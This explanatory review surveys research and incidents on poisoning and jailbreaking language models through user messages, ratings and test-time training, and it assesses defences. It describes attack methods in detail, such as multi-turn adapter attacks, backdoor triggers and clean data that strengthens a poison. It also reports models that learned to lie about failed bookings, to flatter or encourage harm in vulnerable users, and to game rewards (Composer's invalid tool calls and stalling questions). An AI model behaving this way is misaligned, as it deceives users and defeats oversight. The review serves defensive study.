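Almost any further training, even on harmless text, can weaken a model's refusals. To check whether that explained the result, Feng and colleagues kept sending the attack messages but trained the adapter on different text after each reply. They tried harmless messages on the same topic, harmful messages on another topic and harmless instructions on other topics. With each replacement, the attack's success rate was within 8 points of its rate on the frozen model for single answers and within 11 points for best of ten, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Most of the extra success from the updates therefore depended on training text that was both harmful and close to the final request.

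The updates could have helped by changing the weights that produced the final answer, or by changing the model's earlier replies, which remained in the conversation. Feng and colleagues separated these effects on Qwen3-8B by pairing conversations with adapters from different sessions.

| Conversation before the final request | Adapter | One answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the frozen session | Untrained | 59% | 67% |
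| From the frozen session | Trained | 66% | 71% |
| From the session with updates | Untrained | 60% | 80% |
| From the session with updates | Trained | 73% | 85% |
| None | Untrained | 1% | 5% |
| None | Trained | 8% | 35% |

The last two rows show that the adapter weakened the refusals by itself. Without any conversation to prepare the model, training raised best-of-ten success from 5% to 35%. But in a full session, most of the best-of-ten gain on this model came through the earlier replies, which alone raised success from 67% to 80%. The trained adapter added another 5 points. For single answers, the earlier replies added 1 point and the adapter added 13.

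An adapter mainly affected the request it was trained towards. Without a conversation, it raised single-answer compliance with that request from 1% to 8%, while compliance with the other 99 requests averaged 2.1%.

Feng and colleagues explain the attack by extending Hu and colleagues' finding that training on a question also makes its answer more likely. If the later messages closely resemble the final request, training on them should make a compliant answer to that request more likely. Results from two other kinds of multi-turn attack fit this explanation, because their earlier messages contained no openly harmful requests and training on them did not consistently increase the attacks' success.

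The order of the messages mainly changed the effect of the conversation itself. Shuffling the first eleven messages lowered the frozen Qwen3-8B's best-of-ten rate from 67% to 43%, but the updates still added 16 to 26 points across the four models. With the messages in reverse order, the updates added only 3 to 15 points.

The service discards the adapter when the session ends, so the attack does not change the answers other users receive. Merging session adapters into the shared weights would create a larger risk, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

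### Training before each answer

Some systems train briefly before each answer and then restore the original weights, so the training doesn't carry over to the next message. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested whether even this short training weakens refusals. It used 50 harmful requests and counted a request as successful if at least one of ten replies complied.

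The result depended on what the attacker could add to the training data. When the model trained only on the request it was about to answer, the average attack success rate rose from 4% to 17%. The effect was unstable. On Qwen3-8B, the rate reached 16% after one training step but fell back to 2% after five. The rate hardly changed for two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Average success reached 95% if the attacker could also supply five other harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer. It reached 93% if the model trained on the opening words of a compliant answer to the request itself. Model size gave much less protection against these attacks. With five examples, the 70-billion-parameter model complied with 94% of the requests and the 32-billion-parameter model with 78%.

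Someone who can only send chat messages could get the model trained on their request, but could not supply compliant answers to it. Supplying answers requires a service that accepts training examples, such as a commercial fine-tuning service. Antonelli and colleagues repeated their attacks through Tinker, one such service, on an open model with 120 billion parameters. With five examples, every request succeeded, but training on the request alone had no effect.

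The attack by Feng and colleagues also used no answers, yet its adapter alone had a larger effect than training on a single request. Repeated training alone does not seem to explain this. When Feng and colleagues sent the final request at every turn, the updates changed best-of-ten success by at most 2 points on three of the four models. A series of different but related messages may be more effective, although a conversation full of refusals may also have made the model less likely to comply.

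Antonelli and colleagues also found a problem in how researchers measure these attacks. A model trained on one short text may repeat it or write nonsense after an agreeable opening, and a judge model can wrongly classify this as compliance. The standard judge accepted all 50 such replies in their test. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the reply also passed a check for real content. Feng and colleagues used a scoring guide that gives irrelevant replies the lowest score, which should exclude at least some of these errors.

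### When the majority answer becomes the reward

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times. A program treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards the replies that gave it. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied this method to five small models. They trained the models on mathematics problems mixed with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

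In most cases the models became safer. With one set of jailbreaks, the smallest model's rate of harmful answers fell from 41% to 3%. But a model that complied with 82% of another set before training complied with 94% afterwards. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method amplifies whatever a model already tends to do.

The smallest model in their own results was an exception, complying with 74% of the jailbreaks in that other set before training and none afterwards. The way the program counts votes could explain this. When replies contain no number, it compares their last words, and Khattar and colleagues note that refusals tend to end alike while harmful replies end differently. A refusal could therefore be counted as the most common answer even if most replies complied.

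Harmless prompts had a more consistent effect. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary requests to follow instructions, compliance with jailbreaks later rose by 2 to 16 points in all five models. They suggest that training rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them more likely to follow harmful ones too. If so, users can weaken a model's refusals without saying anything false or harmful.

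A deliberate attack worked better. Khattar and colleagues combined a jailbreak and a mathematics problem in each prompt and told the model to answer both. Training on these prompts raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with a separate set of jailbreaks from about 1% to 45%. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems was only 3.3%, so a company monitoring the model's performance would probably have noticed a problem.

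In these experiments, the updates accumulated over all the prompts. If a company used the method on a stream of prompts from many users, one person's prompts could affect the answers others receive.

### Poisoned preferences

Early research on planting harmful behaviour in a shared model gave the attacker more power than a chat user has. In Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker is one of the people a company pays to compare answers. The attacker writes harmful prompts ending in a secret word and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, here the secret word. Anyone who knows the word could then get harmful answers on any subject.

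Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at choosing the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the prompt contained the secret word. But the chatbot trained with the reward model kept refusing until about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. A backdoor for a single subject, murder, needed only 3% but had little effect on other subjects. Models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable.

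Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists small amounts of poisoned data because it already has to cope with honest raters who disagree. To poison 5% of the comparisons, an attacker would have to supply 50,000 of every million, which they acknowledge may be impractical. However, they warn that checking the data could become harder if developers automatically collect feedback from millions of untrusted chat users.

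*PoisonBench* (2024) tested preference poisoning on 21 models. Larger models were not inherently more resistant, and the effect grew with the poisoned share of the data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, 250 malicious documents worked regardless of the amount of clean text. Their models imitated the malicious documents directly, whereas Rando and Tramèr's attack had to mislead a reward model before it could affect the chatbot.

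### Poisoned prompts

A company may also collect only users' prompts, have its model write new answers to them and use a reward model to score the answers. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that prompts alone can still be harmful. Simulated attackers looked for prompts that led to toxic answers which the reward model mistakenly scored highly. Each prompt also contained a common name, such as a politician's, so training rewarded the model for being toxic when that name appeared.

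With 1% of the prompts poisoned, the stronger of the two methods gave Llama 2 7B an average toxicity score of 0.254 on prompts containing the name, about 227% higher than the 0.078 on other prompts. With the weaker method, the score was 0.138 on prompts containing the name, 26.5% higher than the 0.109 on other prompts.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because poisoning more prompts did not steadily strengthen it. When the attackers poisoned 5% of the prompts with the stronger method, the scores were 0.179 with the name and 0.131 without it, a much smaller gap than at 1%. Some of the variation may be due to random differences between training runs.

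Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten users could supply 1% of the prompts. They base this on an early OpenAI project in which the average user contributed about 38 prompts and the training sets held 4,000 to 20,000. But for a large service that trained on 10 million prompts, 1% would be 100,000 prompts, or the contributions of about 2,700 such users.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

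*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthened an attack. If the poisoned share determined the effect, a company should be able to weaken an attack by adding clean data.

Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up another model's traits by training on its output, even when the text is unrelated to those traits, as long as both models started with the same weights.

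A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The extra training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

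Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can link German to either. Training favours the task, because a smaller change to the model is then enough to fit the data. The clean lists show that the task does not call for German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They express this idea in a simple formula:

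L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × N))

L is the strength of the hidden trait when the trigger appears in an ordinary chat, on a scale from 0 to 1. P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

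Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. They chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the close match with the 72% result is not independent evidence for the idea.

Other experiments support the idea that clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. The number of poisoned lists also mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, the model learned the backdoor only when there were about 500 or more poisoned ones.

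The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of an assistant exploiting flaws in how its work was graded, under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked it to do so. They then asked the model unrelated questions and used a judge model to identify misaligned answers, those with harmful aims or advice. Under the same system prompt, 6.7% of answers were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When the training set was the same size but 80% of its examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt, it was 4.5%.

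If an attacker's messages to a chat service all contain the same unusual phrase, honest users' messages on similar subjects could unintentionally provide the necessary contrast by acting as the clean examples. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of conversations by training a model on it alone might then find nothing wrong. But Clarke and colleagues created their own poisoned data, mostly used two small language models, and did not test ratings or corrections from users.

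### Users who reward manipulation

A model can also learn harmful behaviour from users who are not trying to attack it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down depending on how satisfied they were. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had trained to be safe. They trained it with KTO on the simulated ratings, collected new ratings of the updated model and repeated the process.

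In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. Kongsilp's simulated customers also gave mistaken thanks. The booking scenario shows that repeated training on such approval can teach a model to deceive users about things they cannot see.

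In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted support for these. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues then added users who rewarded good advice to the therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and mostly behaved appropriately with the rest. A test with typical users could therefore miss the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no deterioration either.

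This resembles a backdoor triggered by signs of a user's vulnerability, but no attacker planted it. If Clarke and colleagues' explanation is right, ratings from the other 98% of users might even help the model tell the two groups apart. Neither research team tested this.

Williams and colleagues chose the 2% share for their simulation, and it is not an estimate of how many real users would reward such behaviour. On a service with 100 million users, it would be two million people. The simulation may also have made these users unusually easy to recognise, because a language model wrote background details implying that the users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that the scenario with undecided users was unrealistic. The booking scenario depends less on such assumptions, since even a careful user can't accurately rate an action they can't see.

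### Whether a narrow lesson spreads

In some of these experiments, harmful training mostly affected the subject of the training data. The session adapter had little effect on other harmful requests, and the backdoor for prompts about murder worked poorly on other subjects. If harmful training always stayed this narrow, a developer would know where to look for damage.

In other cases, training on a narrow topic had much broader effects. Clarke and colleagues describe a December 2025 experiment on "weird generalization" by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on American bird names that are no longer in use. The model then took on a 19th-century persona when answering questions unrelated to birds. No user supplied the names in this experiment, but an enthusiast for old bird books could do so in good faith.

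Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in open models, but Clarke and colleagues strengthened it by adding clean data. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and received an outdated name for one. The model then showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received names still in use raised this to 71.9%, while the persona remained rare in answers to other users. These percentages may be too high because the judge model was lenient.

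Betley's group found that training a model on insecure code could make it misaligned on unrelated subjects. Hilel and colleagues later used one user's ratings to teach a model to write insecure code, but did not measure whether its behaviour became worse elsewhere. Together, the two results suggest that the ratings attack could have effects beyond insecure code.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a system that searches for sets of about 150 prompts and answers that seem ordinary but teach a model an unwanted behaviour. It produced 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the sets also affected models of other sizes and from other families.

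The system deliberately searched for surprising cases, so these results show that such data exists but don't show that ordinary conversations often contain it. Some of the effects may also be small, because a set only had to raise the behaviour above the range of statistical uncertainty around its original rate and produce it in at least three test answers.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether machine-learning researchers could predict the effects by reading the data. Across 64 datasets, the researchers identified the resulting behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. A person reviewing user conversations for openly harmful content could therefore miss data with harmful effects.

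Ye and colleagues report that training data meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that this was discovered only after the model's release. They do not say that this data came from users, and their own search system wrote or selected both the prompts and the answers in its datasets. An attacker who could only send messages and rate replies would first have to get the model to write suitable answers.

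## What deployed systems have shown

Since at least 2016, companies have released public chatbots that learn from users, some of whom were hostile. Some companies later disclosed much more detail than others. The cause of a public failure is often unclear, because the same offensive reply can come from a change to the chatbot's weights, a change to its system prompt, or the chatbot copying what someone has just typed.

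### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its replies to particular people (Fortune, 2016). Within hours the account was posting racist and political abuse. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended it.

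The public evidence does not establish that users taught Tay to be racist, although people often cite it as an example of this. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay first parroted users and later produced its own offensive conversation. Parroting requires no learning, since a program can copy a user's sentence into its reply without changing any weights. The posts Tay composed could reflect learning, but a chatbot may also continue in the tone of an abusive conversation without learning from it. An abusive reply to a new user who had said nothing abusive would be better evidence of learning, though even that could come from a store of saved phrases.

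A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that the cause was "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft also said that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability. The company did not identify the vulnerability or confirm that users had changed Tay's weights in either statement. The case still shows how quickly people will organise against a public chatbot.

### False reports to Gmail

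Tay's attackers had little to gain except amusement, but spammers earn money when their emails reach an inbox, and they have attacked a feedback button on a much larger scale. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein, who worked on defences against abuse at Google, reports at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not give the number of false reports or say whether any of the attempts worked.

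A false "not spam" report resembles a false thumbs-up, but spammers have more control than people rating a chatbot. They write the emails they label, and can check the result by sending another email to their own account. The filter also has a much simpler task than a language model, because it only has to sort emails into two groups. The Gmail attacks are therefore good evidence that attackers will use false feedback when it benefits them, but weak evidence about what a language model would learn from it.

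Bursztein also describes attacks on ratings and complaints. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking, and a post on a black-market forum discussed how to use Google's systems against a competitor. Black-market forums also routinely sell accounts and IP addresses, so an attacker can buy many false accounts. Bursztein advises developers to assume that attackers will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

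### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot with 175 billion parameters, in August 2022 and said it planned to train it on what the public told it. Users had to be adults and agree not to deliberately provoke the bot into offensive statements. They could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company collected 70,000 conversations within days.

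Many seem to have ignored that condition. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 228,000 of the conversations and classed roughly 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic. The figure depends on a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. A conversation counted as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length (about 23 messages). Some of these users may have been swearing or testing the bot's limits without thinking about how it would be trained.

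Xu and colleagues then checked whether hostile users also gave hostile feedback. They took samples of the bot's messages and asked three crowdworkers to judge each message as good or bad. The table shows how many messages the majority judged good.

| Feedback from the user | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
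| Marked off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Marked inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Feedback from adversarial conversations was still informative. In those conversations, crowdworkers' approval rate was 4.3 percentage points higher for messages that users had liked than for messages without feedback, compared with 6.9 points higher in standard conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was probably genuine. A developer who discarded everything from rude users would therefore lose some honest ratings.

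Ordinary users' feedback was also unreliable by this measure. In standard conversations, crowdworkers approved of more than half the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. Xu and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to how hard it is to judge conversation.

Xu and colleagues used the feedback to train BlenderBot 3x, an improved version of BlenderBot 3. They first compared several methods on a model with 3 billion parameters. Training on users' own messages made the model worse, and training directly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain. The ratings helped when the researchers used them to train a reward model, which then labelled all the bot's messages. Adding crowdworkers' judgements helped further. In the final comparison, human evaluators rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

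BlenderBot 3x shows that a developer can improve a chatbot with feedback from a public that includes many hostile users, provided that paid workers supply some of the judgements. It gives little information about false facts, because the crowdworkers' published reasons for calling a message bad include being inappropriate, off topic or repetitive, but have no separate category for being false.

### The GPT-4o update

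The clearest case of users' ratings contributing to a harmful change in a widely used chatbot is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which involved no known attack. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had long used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training but had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. According to the longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on those ratings, changed how the model handled memory and added fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had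 been keeping sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while an extra signal from users' ratings scores the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the candid answer scores higher overall, 1.25 to 1.05. If they count 1.5 times as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.95 to 1.75. This can happen without any user lying or any change in the primary signal.

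OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. It did not require a test for sycophancy before a launch, and the results of its other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because a small group of users who had tried the new version liked it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If training has taught a model to win approval by being less candid, a trial that measures approval will make the model look better.

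OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the earlier weights removed everything the model had learned from the update, including any improvements.

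OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals or the number of ratings, or show what would have happened without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. But the result fits the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which training on approval taught a model to please users at their expense.

### Musk's request for "divisive facts"

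On 21 June 2025, Elon Musk invited users of X, his social network, to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. He defined these as things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Social Media Today reported more than 100,000 responses.

Many of the claims users posted were false. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists claims that second-hand smoke does not exist, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Some users presumably believed what they posted, while others may have been joking or trying to spoil the data.

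According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, Musk planned to have a new version of Grok rewrite its training data, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain the model on the result. The rewriting step could have filtered out false claims in the replies. But if Grok had accepted a false claim, it might have written it into many documents in varied wording, which experiments by Slocum and colleagues and by O'Neill and colleagues suggest helps a model absorb a falsehood.

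None of these reports shows that xAI, now SpaceXAI, trained Grok on the replies. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists X posts among the model's training data but does not mention Musk's request. The replies were X posts, so some could have entered the data as any other post would, unless the users who wrote them had opted out.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. A few days earlier, xAI had changed Grok's system prompt, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Experts told Czopek that these instructions and the training data probably both played a role, and Musk said that Grok had been too willing to comply with users' prompts. Given these three possible causes, the posts are not evidence that users' replies had changed Grok's weights.

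### Cursor's training loops

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described a much faster way to update a shared model based on users' reactions. It first used the method for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion that a programmer accepts or rejects can be used to train the model.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

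0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed given the same number of opportunities to make them. Most of the benefit came from not showing suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

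In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. A training program then adjusts all the model's weights. If the new version shows no significant decline on a set of tests, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again, so users could receive several new versions in one day.

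Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the new training, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, but they were measured on real users doing their own work, whereas most experiments in earlier sections used simulated users or fixed tests.

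Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. One involved invalid tool calls, which are malformed requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example containing an invalid call, so making one let the model avoid a negative reward. The model learned to do this deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

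The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, so a single conversation would not have revealed the problem. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less often and changed the reward.

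Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to pull off in real use than in simulations, because users trying to get work done will complain. They compare each attempted trick to a bug report. This argument holds for faults that users notice. But if Composer learned to skip security checks, as the model trained by Hillel and colleagues did, users might keep the working code and have no reason to complain. The edit would then look like a success by Cursor's published measures.

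Cursor has not reported any attempt to poison Composer, and it gives no figure for how much one account can contribute. The method needs large batches because individual reactions are noisy, which should limit a single user's influence on common behaviour. Large batches may offer less protection for a programming library that only a few accounts use. Frequent releases would let Cursor replace a bad version within hours, but they leave little time to find a narrow fault before users receive it.

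A later model, Composer 2.5, learned from written hints as well as scores. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes finding a point where the model went wrong and inserting a short hint there. For example, if the model called a tool that did not exist, the hint listed the available tools. The model learns from the hint much as in hindsight distillation and OpenClaw-RL, except that Cursor constructs the hints itself instead of taking them from a user's message. The company does not say whether staff or software writes them.

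In these published accounts, Cursor's users supply evaluative signals and the company supplies the directive ones. A user who lies about how a library works could therefore influence an answer's score but could not dictate the text of a hint.

Cursor users' work can also affect models elsewhere, since SpaceXAI reports that it developed Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5 partly with anonymised Cursor workflow data. Anonymising protects users, but if it removes the link between examples and accounts, the company receiving the data cannot tell whether a hundred similar examples came from a hundred people or one.

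### What chat companies may train on

The largest chat services disclose less about their training than Cursor does, but their terms show whose conversations they can train on. The table covers consumer accounts.

| Company | What it may train on | How a user can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool | A privacy setting |
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions with Claude | An account setting |
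| Meta | Questions to Meta AI, and adults' public posts | An objection form, for people in the EU |
| SpaceXAI | Conversations with Grok, and posts on X | Privacy settings and opt-outs |

In each case, users have to opt out to prevent training. Anthropic used to be an exception. Until September 2025 it trained on consumer chats only if users had switched this on, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic now keeps data for five years if a user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It leaves deleted conversations out of future training, but deletion cannot undo past training.

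Opting out of training does not always exclude conversations on which users give feedback, such as those they rate in ChatGPT. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), lets the company use conversations that users report through its feedback tools, and those flagged for safety review, even after users opt out.

Letting users opt out of training protects their privacy, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who will stay opted in. It may even help the attacker by removing honest users' conversations from the training data. If an attacker supplies 1% of the training conversations and half of the honest users opt out, the attacker's share rises to almost 2%.

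Since 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to summarise their training data. The summaries confirm that some companies use these permissions. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the company trained its Muse Spark model on users' interactions with the model and on data from services such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta had announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would use both kinds of data from the EU. SpaceXAI reports the same for Grok.

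In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answers no to the question about interactions with the model itself. It answers yes to the next question, about its other products, and explains that it may train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex. Readers who see only the first answer may think OpenAI rules out training on users' conversations.

Not every developer trains on users' conversations. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* lists four smaller developers that say they do not, including Hugging Face and Swiss AI. Google answers only three of the EU disclosure form's six questions about data sources, and Maynard warns against reading a blank as a no. All the answers are self-reported and unaudited. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the research group AIAL generally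 gives developers' public summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Even a complete summary lists only kinds of data, so nobody could use it to trace a particular claim to a particular user.

### Attacks on saved memories

Attacks on ChatGPT's saved memories help to show whether anyone would want to plant false information in a chatbot, although they do not change any weights. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier, 2024) summarises the security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that outsiders could place false information in ChatGPT's long-term memory of a user. In a later demonstration, the victim only had to ask ChatGPT to open a web link to a malicious image. From then on, the ChatGPT Mac app sent everything the victim typed, and every reply, to a server Rehberger had chosen.

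Rehberger's demonstration showed what an attacker could gain from the flaw, but not that anyone was trying to exploit it. Microsoft's findings on "AI Recommendation Poisoning" showed that real companies were planting memories to promote themselves, though they often had to persuade people to click a button, one person at a time. A recommendation in the shared weights would be worth more to these companies because it would reach every user without any clicks. It would also be harder to achieve, because a memory takes effect at once, while someone who tries to influence training may wait months without knowing whether it worked.

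### Why a planted falsehood would be hard to confirm

None of these cases is a confirmed example of users planting a specific falsehood in the weights of a deployed language model. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a successful attack is to become public. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that at least one such attack has succeeded. If a success had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing of none would reduce the estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 5% chance, the estimate would fall to about 49%.

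These cases suggest that a developer is unlikely to notice a single false fact that a model has learned from users. The GPT-4o update changed the tone of replies on almost any subject, yet OpenAI recognised the problem only after the new version had been in wide use for a weekend. A false closing day for one museum would affect only the few people who asked about it, and most of them would never report it.

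Someone who suspected an attack would have to trace the error to users' conversations, which only the company can search. The company may no longer have the records, or may have removed the account names from them. It also has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a successful attacker has reasons to keep quiet too. Google did disclose attacks on Gmail, which was unusual, but it did not say whether they had worked.

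Even finding the false claim in users' conversations would not prove that it caused the model's error. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspect conversations and see whether the error disappeared. Only the company could do that, and retraining a large model to investigate one wrong answer would be very expensive.

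## Tests of defences

A company that is unlikely to notice after release that its model has learned something false has to prevent this earlier or limit the damage. Researchers have tested some defences on data from users, but much of the evidence comes from related problems, such as labelling offensive sentences or filtering training sets that an attacker wrote in full.

### Screening messages for harm

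Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, an existing language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, against their twelve-message attack on a session adapter. It classified each of the first eleven messages separately, and the service ended the session at the first unsafe label. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, at message 6.56 on average.

By then the adapter would usually have trained on five or six earlier messages. That makes little difference if the service deletes the adapter along with the session. But a company that pooled messages to train shared weights would also have to find and remove the attacker's earlier messages, which the classifier had labelled safe.

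The researchers did not measure how often the classifier flags harmless conversations. They had 400 ordinary sessions from WildChat but used them only to test another detector. The false alarm rate matters because attacks are probably rare. If one session in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, a million sessions would contain 100 attacks and produce about 10,000 false alarms. Leaving the wrongly flagged conversations out of training would do little harm, but ending them would annoy users.

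Even a perfect harm classifier would let through a politely worded falsehood, because the wording is harmless. Some harmful instructions are just as hard to spot. For example, "Skip the certificate check for now" could come from an attacker or from a programmer testing code on a private network.

The other detector looked for changes in the model instead of harmful words. Antonelli and colleagues had designed it for models that train briefly before each answer. It uses 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer, and measures how much an update lowers the perplexity of those answers. Its score is:

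average decrease / standard deviation of the decreases

A score above 0.770 counts as unsafe. Feng and colleagues applied the detector to Qwen3-8B, comparing the adapter at the start of each session with the one just before the final request. The detector flagged none of the 100 attacks, 73 of which succeeded.

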